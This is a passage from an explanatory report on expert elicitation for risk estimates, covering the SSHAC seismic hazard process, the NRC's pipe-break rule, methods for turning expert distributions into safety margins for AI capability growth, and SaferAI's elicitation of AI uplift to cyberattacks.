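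The committee would count its guidance a success if different groups applied it independently and got results that overlapped within their uncertainty bands. It also wanted the results to stay stable for five to ten years unless important new information appeared. These are reasonable aims for a regulator whose decisions have to last, but meeting them doesn't show that the results are accurate. Two groups can agree and both be wrong, and wide bands overlap more easily.

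The NRC has updated the guidance twice. *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (NUREG-2117) appeared in 2012 and drew on fifteen years of projects. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (NUREG-2213) followed in 2018 and is the version for new studies. Between the two updates, after the Fukushima accident, the NRC had the operators of American power reactors re-examine their seismic hazards. Teams have also used the process in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan.

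### Who takes part

The SSHAC process gives each participant a defined role. A resource expert presents data impartially, including its limits and how researchers collected it. A proponent expert defends a particular model and has to admit its assumptions and weaknesses. Neither helps set the final weights.

Those decisions belong to the technical integration team, whose members are evaluators. They have to consider all the relevant data, models and methods, including ones they dislike, and then build the logic tree. A member may have to criticise a model she developed herself. She can briefly act as its proponent, but only if everyone knows she has changed roles and she is prepared to be impartial again afterwards. The team leader can remove a member who repeatedly fails to be impartial.

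An evaluator's job therefore differs from an expert's on one of Cooke's panels, where each expert reports her own belief. If expert A, who gave her own estimate for the hacking model, were an evaluator, she would have to judge what distribution the whole body of evidence supports. Even if she expected 50, she would have to give some weight to a colleague's well-argued model that predicted 80, or explain in writing why it deserved none.

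The team must also take what the NRC calls intellectual ownership of the result. Its members must be able to explain the technical basis for every model, parameter and weight, and they can't answer a challenge by saying they only recorded someone else's opinion.

### A Level 3 study from start to finish

The NRC recognises four levels of study, and recent large projects have mostly used Level 3. The sponsor, usually the plant's owner, pays for the study and appoints a project manager. One integration team normally deals with earthquake sources and another with ground motion. The project also has a participatory peer review panel, ideally of five people. It is "participatory" because its members start by reviewing the project plan and follow the work from then on, while there is still time to correct mistakes.

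The teams first compile a shared database of papers, maps, earthquake records and earlier studies. At the first workshop, resource experts present the data, and the teams identify the questions that matter most to the hazard estimate. An analyst may show them early calculations, but the NRC advises rescaling the results so that the teams can't see the actual hazard. Otherwise they might become attached to a number, or notice that the hazard is approaching the level for which the plant was designed.

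The second workshop is about competing models. In the invented example, the proponents of X and Y would present their cases, and the team would ask them which recordings each model is based on and whether those recordings apply to this site. The team would then draft its tree in working meetings, with members of the review panel observing.

At the third workshop, the team sees the hazard results its draft produces. It would find that model Y accounts for 71% of the mean hazard with a weight of only 0.2, which is a good reason to reconsider that weight. The panel questions the team directly at this workshop. It can ask why Y didn't get a weight of 0.1, which would lower the mean by about a third. But it can't impose its own preference, because its job is to judge whether the team has justified the model.

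The team then revises its tree and explains the final version to the panel before the analyst runs the last calculations. The report must be detailed enough for an outsider to reproduce those calculations, and explain why the team left out any models that other specialists had proposed. Finally, the panel writes a closure letter stating whether the study followed the process and whether the team adequately defended its technical judgments. Even a favourable letter doesn't oblige the regulator to accept the result.

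### The four levels

All four levels have the same aim and require evaluation, documentation and continuous peer review. They differ in the number of people involved and how much they interact:

| | Who builds the logic tree | Contact with outside experts | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | A small team | None required; the team reviews the literature | At least two reviewers |
| Level 2 | A small team, or one for each subject | Interviews or correspondence | Two or more, who also comment on the draft model |
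| Level 3 | Teams of five or more members | Workshops | Ideally five, who also question the teams at a workshop |
| Level 4 | Several experts or teams, each with its own tree | Workshops | As in Level 3 |

In a Level 4 study, a technical facilitator integrator challenges each expert or team in separate meetings and then combines their trees. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally reassuring. The large increase in cost and effort comes between Levels 2 and 3. Budnitz and colleagues wrote in 1997 that the most important applications could justify spending a million dollars or more.

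The NRC expects higher-level studies to be more likely to capture the full uncertainty, because more people take part and challenge one another. This argument is plausible, but it is based only on procedure. Showing that Level 3 studies are better would require comparing their estimates with later observations, or at least giving the same problem to teams at different levels.

### What the distribution is supposed to represent

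The NRC wants a study to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range gives the upper and lower limits. An interpretation is technically defensible if the team can justify it from the data, models and methods it has evaluated. In the toy tree, the range for 0.3 g is 0.00005 to 0.002 a year. Either the mean or the median could serve as the best estimate, although the mean is more than five times as high.

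The NRC tells teams to exclude interpretations they find indefensible, rather than keep them with tiny weights just to appear inclusive. It also warns that published models alone may not cover the full range of possibilities. The team may therefore have to build new models, because a logic tree gives no probability to a possibility that isn't on any of its branches.

In the 1997 guidance, Budnitz and colleagues instead wanted studies to represent the views that the larger "informed technical community" would hold if it carried out the study itself. "Informed" meant that every member of this imaginary community had seen the project's database and taken part in its discussions. According to the NRC, people often ignored this condition and thought that the team was supposed to survey the profession. Budnitz and colleagues had encouraged that reading by comparing the integrator to a "pollster"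 and the panel to a sample of the expert community.

In 2012 the NRC therefore changed the goal to technically defensible interpretations and renamed the "community distribution" the "integrated distribution". The new wording fits what teams do and makes it easier to justify including an unpopular but well-supported model in the logic tree. It also gives the team more power, since its members decide what counts as defensible. Outsiders could in principle check a claim about what seismologists believe by asking them, but they can check which interpretations are defensible only by repeating the argument.

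The NRC now advises against calling the process "expert elicitation" because it associates the term with methods that assume experts already have their answers. Participants in a SSHAC study are instead supposed to learn from the data and from one another. The term still fits in its broader sense, because experts supply the probabilities used as weights on a logic tree.

### Can documented challenge replace a test?

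The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the centre, body and range, and says the study would be unnecessary if one existed. Confidence has to come from following the process faithfully and from the review panel's endorsement.

Defenders of the process can also raise serious objections to relying on seed questions alone. The questions would have to come from earthquakes already observed, and an expert who estimates moderate shaking well may be no better than her colleagues at estimating shaking that occurs once in 10,000 years. Also, an evaluator isn't supposed to report her own opinion, so a score for her personal calibration might not reflect how well she does her job.

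They don't justify having no test at all. Seed questions can still test the people who give the probabilities, and part of a hazard model can be tested directly. Before the next moderate earthquake in the region, a ground-motion team could state 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the shaking at a hundred instruments. If the recordings fell outside the 90% ranges far more often than one time in ten, that would count against the model. The recordings from one earthquake would not be fully independent, so several earthquakes would make a better test. Failing it would be a good reason to distrust the model's estimates for rare earthquakes, though passing wouldn't validate them.

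Critics mainly worry that the process can certify an error that everyone shares. Reviewers come from the same field as the team and have mostly learned from the same papers. They are good at noticing a missing dataset or an unexplained weight, but less likely to question an assumption they all make. The team must invite proponents of controversial models, which helps if somebody has already developed the right alternative.

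Overconfidence is a shared error of this kind. The NRC recognises that experts tend to make their distributions too narrow, but claims that the most effective remedy is to make experts aware of their biases and encourage them to resist those biases. Cooke's panels give little support to this claim, because most of his experts were poorly calibrated even though they had practised before answering. Direct challenge by colleagues may work better than a warning, but nobody can tell how much better without scoring the experts.

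Japan's official hazard assessments before March 2011 are an example of a shared error. They did not allow for a magnitude 9 earthquake off the Tohoku coast, although some geologists had already found deposits from very large tsunamis there. These assessments were not SSHAC studies. A SSHAC team would have had to consider the geologists' interpretation and explain any decision to reject it, but it might still have given that interpretation too little weight.

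### The Swiss dispute

The best-known dispute over the process concerned PEGASOS, a study of the Swiss nuclear sites and the first Level 4 study outside the United States. Four teams described the earthquake sources, and five experts assessed ground motion. In 2005 Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at the Gösgen nuclear plant, argued in *Engineering Geology* that the estimated hazard was unrealistically high and that the method inflated it by letting the experts' uncertainties accumulate. Roger Musson and other participants in the study replied that Klügel's attempt to check the results was unsound. Three members of the original committee, including its chairman, also defended the process in print.

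Klügel's employer had an obvious interest in a lower hazard, and several of his opponents were defending their own work, but neither fact settles the argument. His concern about the mean is legitimate because, as in the toy tree, a few pessimistic branches with little weight can dominate it. But that doesn't make the mean wrong. If there is a 6% chance that the yearly rate is 0.002, a decision-maker should take it into account. The main question is whether those branches deserve their weights, and a closure letter can't settle that. The Swiss operators later paid for a refinement of the study that included new measurements at the sites, which is a better way to narrow the uncertainty than arguing about the existing weights.

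### What observation can show

Instruments at nuclear plants can test only part of a hazard curve. Suppose all 69 Livermore sites recorded ground motion for 40 years, giving 2,760 site-years of data. For a level of shaking with an estimated yearly rate of 0.01, we would expect about 28 exceedances, enough for a useful test. For a level with an estimated rate of 0.0001, we would expect only 0.28, so the chance of seeing none would be 76%.

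Counting exceedances might still reveal a large underestimate. If the true rate were ten times higher, at 0.001, the chance of at least one exceedance would be 94%. But an overestimate of the kind Klügel alleged would be almost impossible to detect this way. If the true rate were a tenth of the estimate, the chance of no exceedances would be 97%, compared with 76% if the estimate were right. These figures treat the sites as independent, although one earthquake can shake several of them.

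Geologists can check hazard curves over longer periods than instruments cover by studying fragile rock formations, such as boulders balanced on narrow bases. If a boulder has stood for 10,000 years where a hazard curve implies several episodes of shaking strong enough to topple it, the curve is probably too high. This evidence needs careful interpretation because researchers have to estimate how long the boulder has been balanced and how much shaking it could survive, and they can't count the boulders that fell.

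### What an AI study would lack

A SSHAC team begins with competing physical models. Each ground-motion model predicts shaking from magnitude and distance, and the team can compare those predictions with recordings before it assigns weights. Team members may disagree strongly about a model, but they know what it predicts and what data would count against it. AI has scaling laws for benchmark performance, but no comparable set of tested models for predicting real harm from benchmark scores. Experts could still draw a logic tree for that step, but many of its branches would contain only their opinions, and the panel would have little besides other opinions to check them against.

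The process also needs data that everyone involved can see. Seismologists have catalogues of past earthquakes and recordings from many instruments, and the NRC expects the project's database to be available to all the evaluators. Much of the comparable evidence on AI, such as internal test results and records of attempted misuse, belongs to individual developers. A team that relied on published results would miss much of it, and a team of one developer's employees would conflict with the NRC's advice that no single organisation should dominate. Developers could partly solve this by giving a joint team confidential access to their results.

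A study of AI capabilities could also go out of date much faster than a seismic one. The committee hoped for hazard estimates that would last five to ten years, which is realistic because faults change slowly. The European Code's normal reporting cycle is only six months, and a full Level 3 study with three workshops could be out of date before the panel wrote its closure letter. An AI developer might do better to run a large study occasionally and make small, reviewed updates in between. The NRC similarly lets owners use a Level 1 study to check whether new evidence has made an existing hazard estimate out of date.

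## Turning an elicited distribution into a margin

To turn a distribution into a safety margin, someone has to decide how large a chance of harm to accept, however carefully the experts were scored or questioned. That decision is a value judgment, because a wider margin protects people from harm but delays useful products. The experts have no special authority to make that trade-off.

### A margin for six months of growth

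Suppose a developer measures capability by task length, meaning how long a skilled person would need for the hardest hacking tasks that a model completes half the time. The developer expects serious harm at a task length of 40 hours and tests its models every six months. A panel estimates the doubling time of task length, giving 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of 2.5, 4 and 8 months. These numbers are invented for illustration.

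If task length doubles every T months, it grows over six months by a factor of:

G = 2^(6/T)

The median doubling time of 4 months gives growth of 2.8 times before the next test. A shorter doubling time means faster growth, so the 5% quantile of doubling time, 2.5 months, gives the 95% quantile of growth, 5.3 times. The 95% quantile of doubling time, 8 months, gives growth of only 1.7 times. To keep the chance of a model reaching 40 hours before the next test to 5%, the developer has to act once the model reaches about 7.6 hours, roughly a fifth of the harmful level. If the developer planned for median growth instead, it would act at 14 hours, and a model just below that would have almost an even chance of passing 40 hours before the next test.

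| Accepted chance of passing 40 hours before the next test | Growth to allow for | Task length at which to act |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 14 hours |
| 5% | 5.3 | 7.6 hours |
| 1% | 6.8 to 7.5 | 5.3 to 5.9 hours |
| 0.1% | 9.1 to 12.4 | 3.2 to 4.4 hours |

The last two rows contain ranges because the panel gave no quantiles beyond 5% and 95%, so the analyst has to assume a shape for the tail. The lower growth figures assume that growth is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. The higher figures assume instead that the doubling time is lognormal. Both curves pass through the panel's median and its fast-growth quantile. A developer who wants one-in-a-thousand protection should therefore ask the panel for more extreme quantiles, or admit that the analyst's choice of curve partly determines the margin.

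Accepting a given probability of harm implies a judgment about how bad the harm is relative to the cost of preventing it. Suppose stronger safeguards cost c and would fully prevent a harm valued at L. If p is the chance of that harm without them, they are worth having when p × L is greater than c, or when p is greater than c/L. A 5% limit on p therefore suits someone who considers the harm 20 times as bad as the cost of the safeguards. If the harm is 1,000 times as bad, the limit should be 0.1%. The developer pays for the safeguards, but the hospital's patients would suffer most of the harm, so a developer that chooses its own limit is likely to choose a higher one than the public would.

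Whoever sets the limit also has to specify whose risk it covers. If ten developers each had a model just below their own action level, and the models' chances of passing 40 hours before the next test were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%.

Timing affects the margin as much as the choice of quantile does. If the developer tested every three months, the 95% value of growth would be 2.3, and it could wait until 17 hours to act. If it tested every six months and then needed two months to install the safeguards, it would have to cover eight months of growth and act at 4.4 hours.

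### How seismic hazard becomes a design motion

Nuclear engineers use a published formula for this step. It appears in Regulatory Guide 1.208, which the NRC issued in 2007, and it adapts a method from ASCE 43, a standard of the American Society of Civil Engineers. The engineer starts from the mean hazard curve, which for recent plants comes from a SSHAC study. He reads off two accelerations: one that the site exceeds with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and a stronger one with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. If R is the ratio of the stronger to the weaker, then:

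design motion = (1-in-10,000 acceleration) × (0.6 × R^0.8, or 1 if that is larger)

The multiplier is called the design factor. At a site where the two accelerations are 0.3 g and 0.6 g, R is 2, the design factor is 1.04 and the design motion is 0.31 g. At a site where they are 0.3 g and 0.9 g, R is 3, the design factor is 1.44 and the design motion is 0.43 g. Both sites have the same 1-in-10,000 shaking, but the second plant has to be stronger because rarer earthquakes there are much worse.

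The constants are chosen to meet a target: a yearly chance of about 1 in 100,000 that a component will begin to deform significantly and permanently. Shaking at a site will usually exceed the design motion more often than that, so engineers also rely on the plant's reserve strength. Building codes and material tests ensure that a component designed for 0.31 g will very probably survive more. An AI developer could also fix a target and a formula before seeing the panel's numbers, but it could not rely on reserve strength in the same way, because nobody has measured how much capability its safeguards can withstand.

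The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Seismic Hazard Report* template describes how staff use the same two hazard levels when they reassess existing plants. Staff also estimate how much soil amplifies shaking, using many alternative models. If the models agree too closely, staff guard against overconfidence by spreading the estimates apart until their logarithms have a standard deviation of at least 0.15, as a SSHAC study had recommended. A developer could set a similar minimum spread for AI forecasts, in case panel members agree only because they have all read the same papers. Ideally, the developer would base that minimum on how far earlier forecasts missed.

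### How the regulator allowed for uncertainty about pipe breaks

The margin for pipe breaks is a closer parallel, because the experts were estimating something that had never happened. American rules require a reactor's emergency cooling system to cope with a complete break in the largest coolant pipe, with water escaping from both ends. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) finds no such break in commercial reactors in more than 20,000 reactor-years of operation. That record is too short to show that the yearly chance per reactor is as low as 1 in 100,000. Even if the chance were 15 times higher, there would still be about a 5% probability of seeing no break in 20,000 reactor-years.

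The NRC therefore used expert elicitation to estimate how often breaks of different sizes occur. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (Tregoning, Abramson and Scott, 2008) reports the results, which draw on operating records, calculations of how cracks grow, and the panel's knowledge of plants and materials. The panel members worked from a set of base cases and had to give reasons for their estimates. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, they generally agreed about what causes breaks, but their estimates varied widely and each member was very uncertain.

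The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to use these estimates to set a "transition break size". Plants would still analyse breaks up to this size under the existing strict assumptions. They would also have to show that they could cope with larger breaks, but could use less conservative assumptions to do so. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2009), the agency started from breaks expected once in 100,000 reactor-years and used the 95% estimate of their diameter, to allow for uncertainty in the expert elicitation.

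That still left more than one answer, because the result depended on how the analysts averaged the panel's frequencies. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a break at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 10,000, the geometric mean is 1 in 100,000, but the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 20,000. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff told a public meeting that there was no standardised approach for analysing such responses. The agency calculated the break size both ways and then looked at the pipes attached to the main cooling circuit:

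| Type of reactor | 95% size, geometric mean | 95% size, arithmetic mean | Attached pipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurised-water | 6 inches | 10 inches | 12 to 14 inches (10.1 to 11.2 inside) |
| Boiling-water | 13 inches | 20 inches | 18 to 24 inches |

For pressurised-water reactors, the choice of average changes the area of the break by a factor of almost three. The NRC based the transition break size on the attached pipes at each plant, reasoning that a break of a given size is more likely to be a complete break of a smaller pipe than a hole in a larger one. This gave the transition break size a physical basis and made the choice of average less important, because the pipes were about as large as the higher estimate or larger.

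The panel had considered only breaks caused by the deterioration of materials, so the NRC had to deal with other causes separately. A study of earthquakes found that a pipe would fail in a very rare earthquake only if it already had a large crack, about 30% of the way through the wall and 145 degrees around the pipe. The NRC decided not to increase the break size any further for earthquakes, but it would have required each plant to show that the study's conclusion applied to it.

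Industry groups thought the result too cautious. The Westinghouse Owners Group argued that a frequency of 1 in 100,000 corresponded to a break of only three or four inches in a pressurised-water reactor, but it accepted the attached pipes as a reasonable basis, partly because plants would benefit substantially even from the larger size. Owners of boiling-water reactors wanted to use the 95% estimate with nothing added. The same frequency could therefore correspond to a break of anywhere from three inches to more than eleven, depending on the allowances.

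### What became of the transition break size

The NRC first proposed the rule in 2005. In 2006 its independent advisory committee on reactor safety recommended against issuing the rule in that form, mainly because the committee wanted more protection against large breaks. After the 2009 revision, the staff sent a final version to the commissioners in December 2010 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Risk-Informed Activities Public Website*, 2016). The commissioners never put it into force. In January 2016 the staff listed it among work to drop in a review of priorities, and that October the NRC explained the decision to discontinue it in a notice (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2016). The decision was about priorities, so it is weak evidence about whether the experts' estimates were sound.

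In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revived the idea in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The document proposes a new voluntary rule with a transition break size, and explains how the agency derived the original size from the same expert elicitation. When analysing breaks larger than the transition size, operators would no longer have to assume that outside power fails or that another component fails at the same time. In its announcement, the agency describes the wider package as removing "unnecessary conservatism".

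The estimates were more than twenty years old by then, so the NRC had commissioned a check. *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates* (Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues, 2025) reports newer simulations of cracking pipes and an analysis of operating records up to mid-2024. The simulated frequencies were within or below the range of the original base cases. For larger breaks, the analysis of operating records gave frequencies at least ten times lower than the original estimates.

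This is reassuring, but it only partly tests the experts. The records contain cracks and leaks, not large breaks. To estimate how often large breaks happen, Sallaberry and colleagues needed the chance that a damaged pipe would break, which they derived from the original panel's own estimates. The tenfold fall therefore reflects better inspection and maintenance since 2004, but doesn't show that the panel was right about how often damage leads to a break.

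An AI developer could borrow two features of the proposed rule. First, the requirements become stricter in steps, so a developer might introduce cheap safeguards at a wide margin and expensive ones closer to the harmful level. Second, the 2009 version specified what would happen if the estimates got worse. The NRC would review the frequencies periodically and could change the transition break size or make plants undo changes that were no longer safe.

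### Combining experts who disagree

AI experts may disagree even more than the pipe-break panel did. Suppose one expert gives 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2 as her quantiles for six-month growth, and another gives 2.5, 4 and 8, so their 90% ranges don't overlap. With equal weights, averaging the distributions gives a 95% value of about 7.6, while averaging the quantiles gives (2.2 + 8)/2 = 5.1. The developer would have to act at 5.3 hours under the first method and 7.8 hours under the second.

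The higher figure comes almost entirely from the second expert. The first gives hardly any probability to growth above 2.5, so the top 5% of the combined distribution is roughly the top 10% of the second expert's. If the developer used 5.1 and called it a 95% margin, the chance of exceeding it would be about 20% under the combined distribution.

Averaging quantiles also makes the answer depend on the units. Growth of 2.2 corresponds to a doubling time of 5.3 months, and growth of 8 to one of 2 months. Averaging these doubling times gives about 3.6 months, which corresponds to a margin of 3.1, whereas averaging the growth figures directly gives 5.1. Averaging distributions largely avoids this problem, but the result still depends somewhat on how the analyst fills in the curve between the quantiles. A lognormal curve would give 6.9 instead of 7.6.

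No formula resolves the experts' disagreement. The median of the combined distribution is about 2.4, which lies in the gap between the two experts' ranges. If performance weighting gave all the weight to one expert, the developer would allow for growth by a factor of either 2.2 or 8, and would act at either 18 hours or 5. The developer should find out why the experts differ before averaging their estimates, as a SSHAC team would.

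### Combining growth with under-elicitation

The margin in these examples covers only growth, but under the European Code it should also account for under-elicitation. A cautious developer might multiply the 95% values for each source of error, but the resulting margin is usually larger than the 95% value for the combined error.

We can treat each source as a best estimate multiplied by an error factor. If both factors are lognormal with a median of 1, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% value of each is exp(1.645 × 0.4), or 1.93. Each factor is then about as uncertain as the panel's growth forecast, whose 95% value was 1.9 times the median. Multiplying the two 95% values gives 3.7.

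But both errors are unlikely to be large at once if they are independent. The variances of the logarithms add, so the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of:

√(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57

The 95% value of the product is therefore about 2.5. The chance that the product exceeds 3.7 is 1%, so a developer who multiplies the two values has chosen a 99% margin without saying so. With median growth of 2.8 and a best estimate of no under-elicitation, the developer would act at 3.8 hours instead of 5.6. The gap between the multiplied value and the true 95% value grows with each added factor. With a third factor of the same size, for uncertainty about the level at which harm begins, multiplying would give 7.2, compared with a true 95% value of 3.1.

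Positive correlation between the errors narrows the gap. If the logarithms have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation becomes 0.4 × √(2(1 + ρ)). A correlation of 0.5 raises the 95% value of the product from 2.5 to 3.1, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 3.7. Some correlation is likely in practice, because a panel that underestimates what better software tools can do for a model will probably underestimate both how much the evaluators missed and how fast performance will rise. A developer with no good estimate of the correlation can multiply the 95% values as a cautious default for lognormal factors like these, as long as it says so.

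It could instead avoid the problem by asking the panel for a single figure that covers both, as in the earlier hacking example. This also prevents double counting. If evaluators overlook a tool that exists today, the capability they miss is under-elicitation now, but it will look like growth if they use the tool in the next test.

### Lohn's objection to a single distribution

All of these calculations assume that experts can express their ignorance as probabilities. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that ignorance matters far more than chance in AI risk, and that a probability distribution imposes a structure the evidence rarely justifies.

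Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side in six is known to have a star, so what he calls the Belief in a star is 1/6. Only two sides are known to be blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who extrapolates from the three visible sides would put the probability at 1/3, and someone who gives each hidden side an even chance of having a star would put it at 42%, but neither number shows that half the die is hidden.

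Lohn would have experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He calculates a probability by dividing the first part by the sum of the first two. An expert who gives 0.25, 0.75 and 0 then gets the same probability, 25%, as one who gives 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, even though the first claims to have all the relevant evidence and the second has almost none.

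This serious criticism of single probabilities also applies, to some extent, to distributions. An expert who has no idea how fast task length will grow in extreme cases must still write down a 95% quantile. Once the analyst averages that expert's answers with the others, nobody can tell from the result how much was evidence and how much was a guess.

Belief and Plausibility would not necessarily set a better margin. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. The combined result depends on what they meant by the remaining 85% and 80%, and on the rule for handling conflict between the experts. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

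| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Suppose a developer accepts at most a 5% chance that a model will pass 40 hours before its next test. With the numbers in the last row, the developer should act if it uses Plausibility and wait if it uses Belief, so someone has to choose the measure as well as the limit. A developer using Plausibility would act almost all the time, because the evidence can seldom rule out fast growth. Using Belief would mean waiting for positive evidence of danger, but a margin is meant to prompt action before that evidence arrives.

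A developer that refuses to state a probability still has to decide whether to release the model, and if it does, it is acting as though the chance of harm were below its limit. Stating the distribution lets other people see that assumption, and they can test the expert on seed questions. An expert who claims complete ignorance on every question always gives a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1, so no outcome could prove her wrong.

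Lohn concedes that the different rules can give varied and even paradoxical results, and that experts may be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. His main aim is to describe risk more clearly rather than to measure it more accurately. He is also writing mostly about existential catastrophes, for which there is no record. Developers can measure task length every few months and compare the result with the forecast, so his criticism applies more strongly to estimates of how much harm a given task length would make possible.

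He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A developer could easily ask its panel both questions. It could also publish the margin implied by each expert's distribution alongside the combined margin. In the example of the two experts who disagree, the growth to allow for would then be listed as 2.2 for the first expert, 8 for the second and 7.6 for the combined distribution. If the second expert's answer turned out to depend on one untested tool, the developer could test that tool before its next review.

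## What experts have estimated about AI uplift in cyber and biological risk

The growth margins were counted back from a task length of 40 hours, where the developer expected serious harm to begin, but the example assumed that level. To estimate it, a panel has to judge uplift, meaning how much more damage people could do with a model of a given ability. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has asked experts on cyberattacks to judge this, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has asked experts on epidemics.

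### Splitting a harm into factors

Few people could say directly how much yearly damage an AI system would add. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, therefore split each scenario of deliberate misuse into four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack four hospitals a year, 10% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If an AI system raises these figures to 60 groups, five attacks each, a 15% success rate and $1.2 million per success, the expected damage rises to $54 million a year. That is 2.7 times as high, although no single factor grew by more than half.

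Murray and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions into 14 tactics, and assume that every step they include has to succeed. Experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous one worked. With ten steps at 80% each, an attack succeeds 11% of the time, and at 85% each it succeeds 20% of the time, so estimates that are five percentage points too high at every step would nearly double the result. Splitting an attack into steps makes each question easier, but experts may imagine different methods of attack for different steps, and the combined estimate may then not describe any attack that could happen.

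The full method has six steps. Analysts choose the scenarios, split them into factors, and use incident records and case studies to estimate what each factor's value would be without AI. They then pick benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that indicate the relevant abilities, ask experts how each factor changes as a model solves harder tasks, and combine the answers into a distribution of total harm.

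A domain expert reviews the values without using AI. To test whether such reviews catch errors, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three errors. A reviewer who starts from a finished model may also stay closer to its numbers than if he had built it himself.

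For the uplift estimates, the analysts show experts a benchmark task and ask what value the factor would take if this were the hardest task the model could solve. The model counts as solving a task if it succeeds more than 90% of the time on that task and on all easier ones. The answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty form a curve relating benchmark performance to harm. A developer can then choose the most harm it would accept and find the task at which the curve reaches that amount. That task marks the harmful capability level from which to measure a safety margin.

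### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI questions its experts using the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's answers in between. Each expert first studies the question and answers alone. The group then discusses the answers, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically. The discussion lets experts share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, as in SHELF, but they don't have to agree on a final distribution.

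For each question in the IDEA protocol, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. She might say that a criminal group's chance of success is between 30% and 60%, most likely 40%, and that she is 80% confident in that range. In Cooke's method, experts instead give values for fixed quantiles. The IDEA protocol lets experts set their own confidence level because its developers believe this reduces overconfidence.

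To turn these four numbers into a distribution, Murray and colleagues treat the best guess as the peak of a curve and fit the curve to the stated range. The expert hasn't said how her remaining 20% probability divides between values below 30% and values above 60%, so the choice of curve partly determines the split. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers use a curve that assigns zero probability above a maximum value. This suits a safety margin poorly, because the margin depends on the upper tail.

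SaferAI had its experts practice with simple calibration exercises, and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) questioned their reasoning. But it weighted all the experts equally and didn't use seed questions to score them. The result therefore depends on discussion and documented reasons, as in a SSHAC study, though SaferAI's process was shorter and had no participatory review panel.

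### The 2025 pilot

SaferAI first tried the approach on a single factor. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe a criminal group that attacks a large American company. They asked only about the chance that the group succeeds in developing and deploying its malware after getting in through a deceptive email. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated this chance at 25% without AI.

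The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles rated for difficulty by how long the fastest human team needed for each. Murray and colleagues chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. They invited twenty experts, and eleven accepted. Two of those couldn't attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded the responses of two experts who had misread the question.

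The whole workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each puzzle. The experts worked in two separate groups, and their final estimates of the chance of success were:

| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
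| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of late 2024 raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The experts disagreed more than the second range shows. The published table of answers lists five final estimates for the hardest puzzle: 70%, 70% and 75% in Group A, and 38% and 38% in Group B. Their average is 58%, 12 percentage points from the nearest estimate.

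Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that puzzles are isolated problems while real malware development involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. The organisers had spread colleagues from the same organisation across both groups, so differences between employers probably don't explain the split. Discussion clearly had some influence, since one member of Group B wrote that it had persuaded them to focus less on the puzzle's difficulty and more on whether it resembled a real network. The groups differed on the second puzzle before discussing it, but each had already discussed the first. With so few people, we can't tell whether the discussions caused the split or like-minded experts happened to be in the same group.

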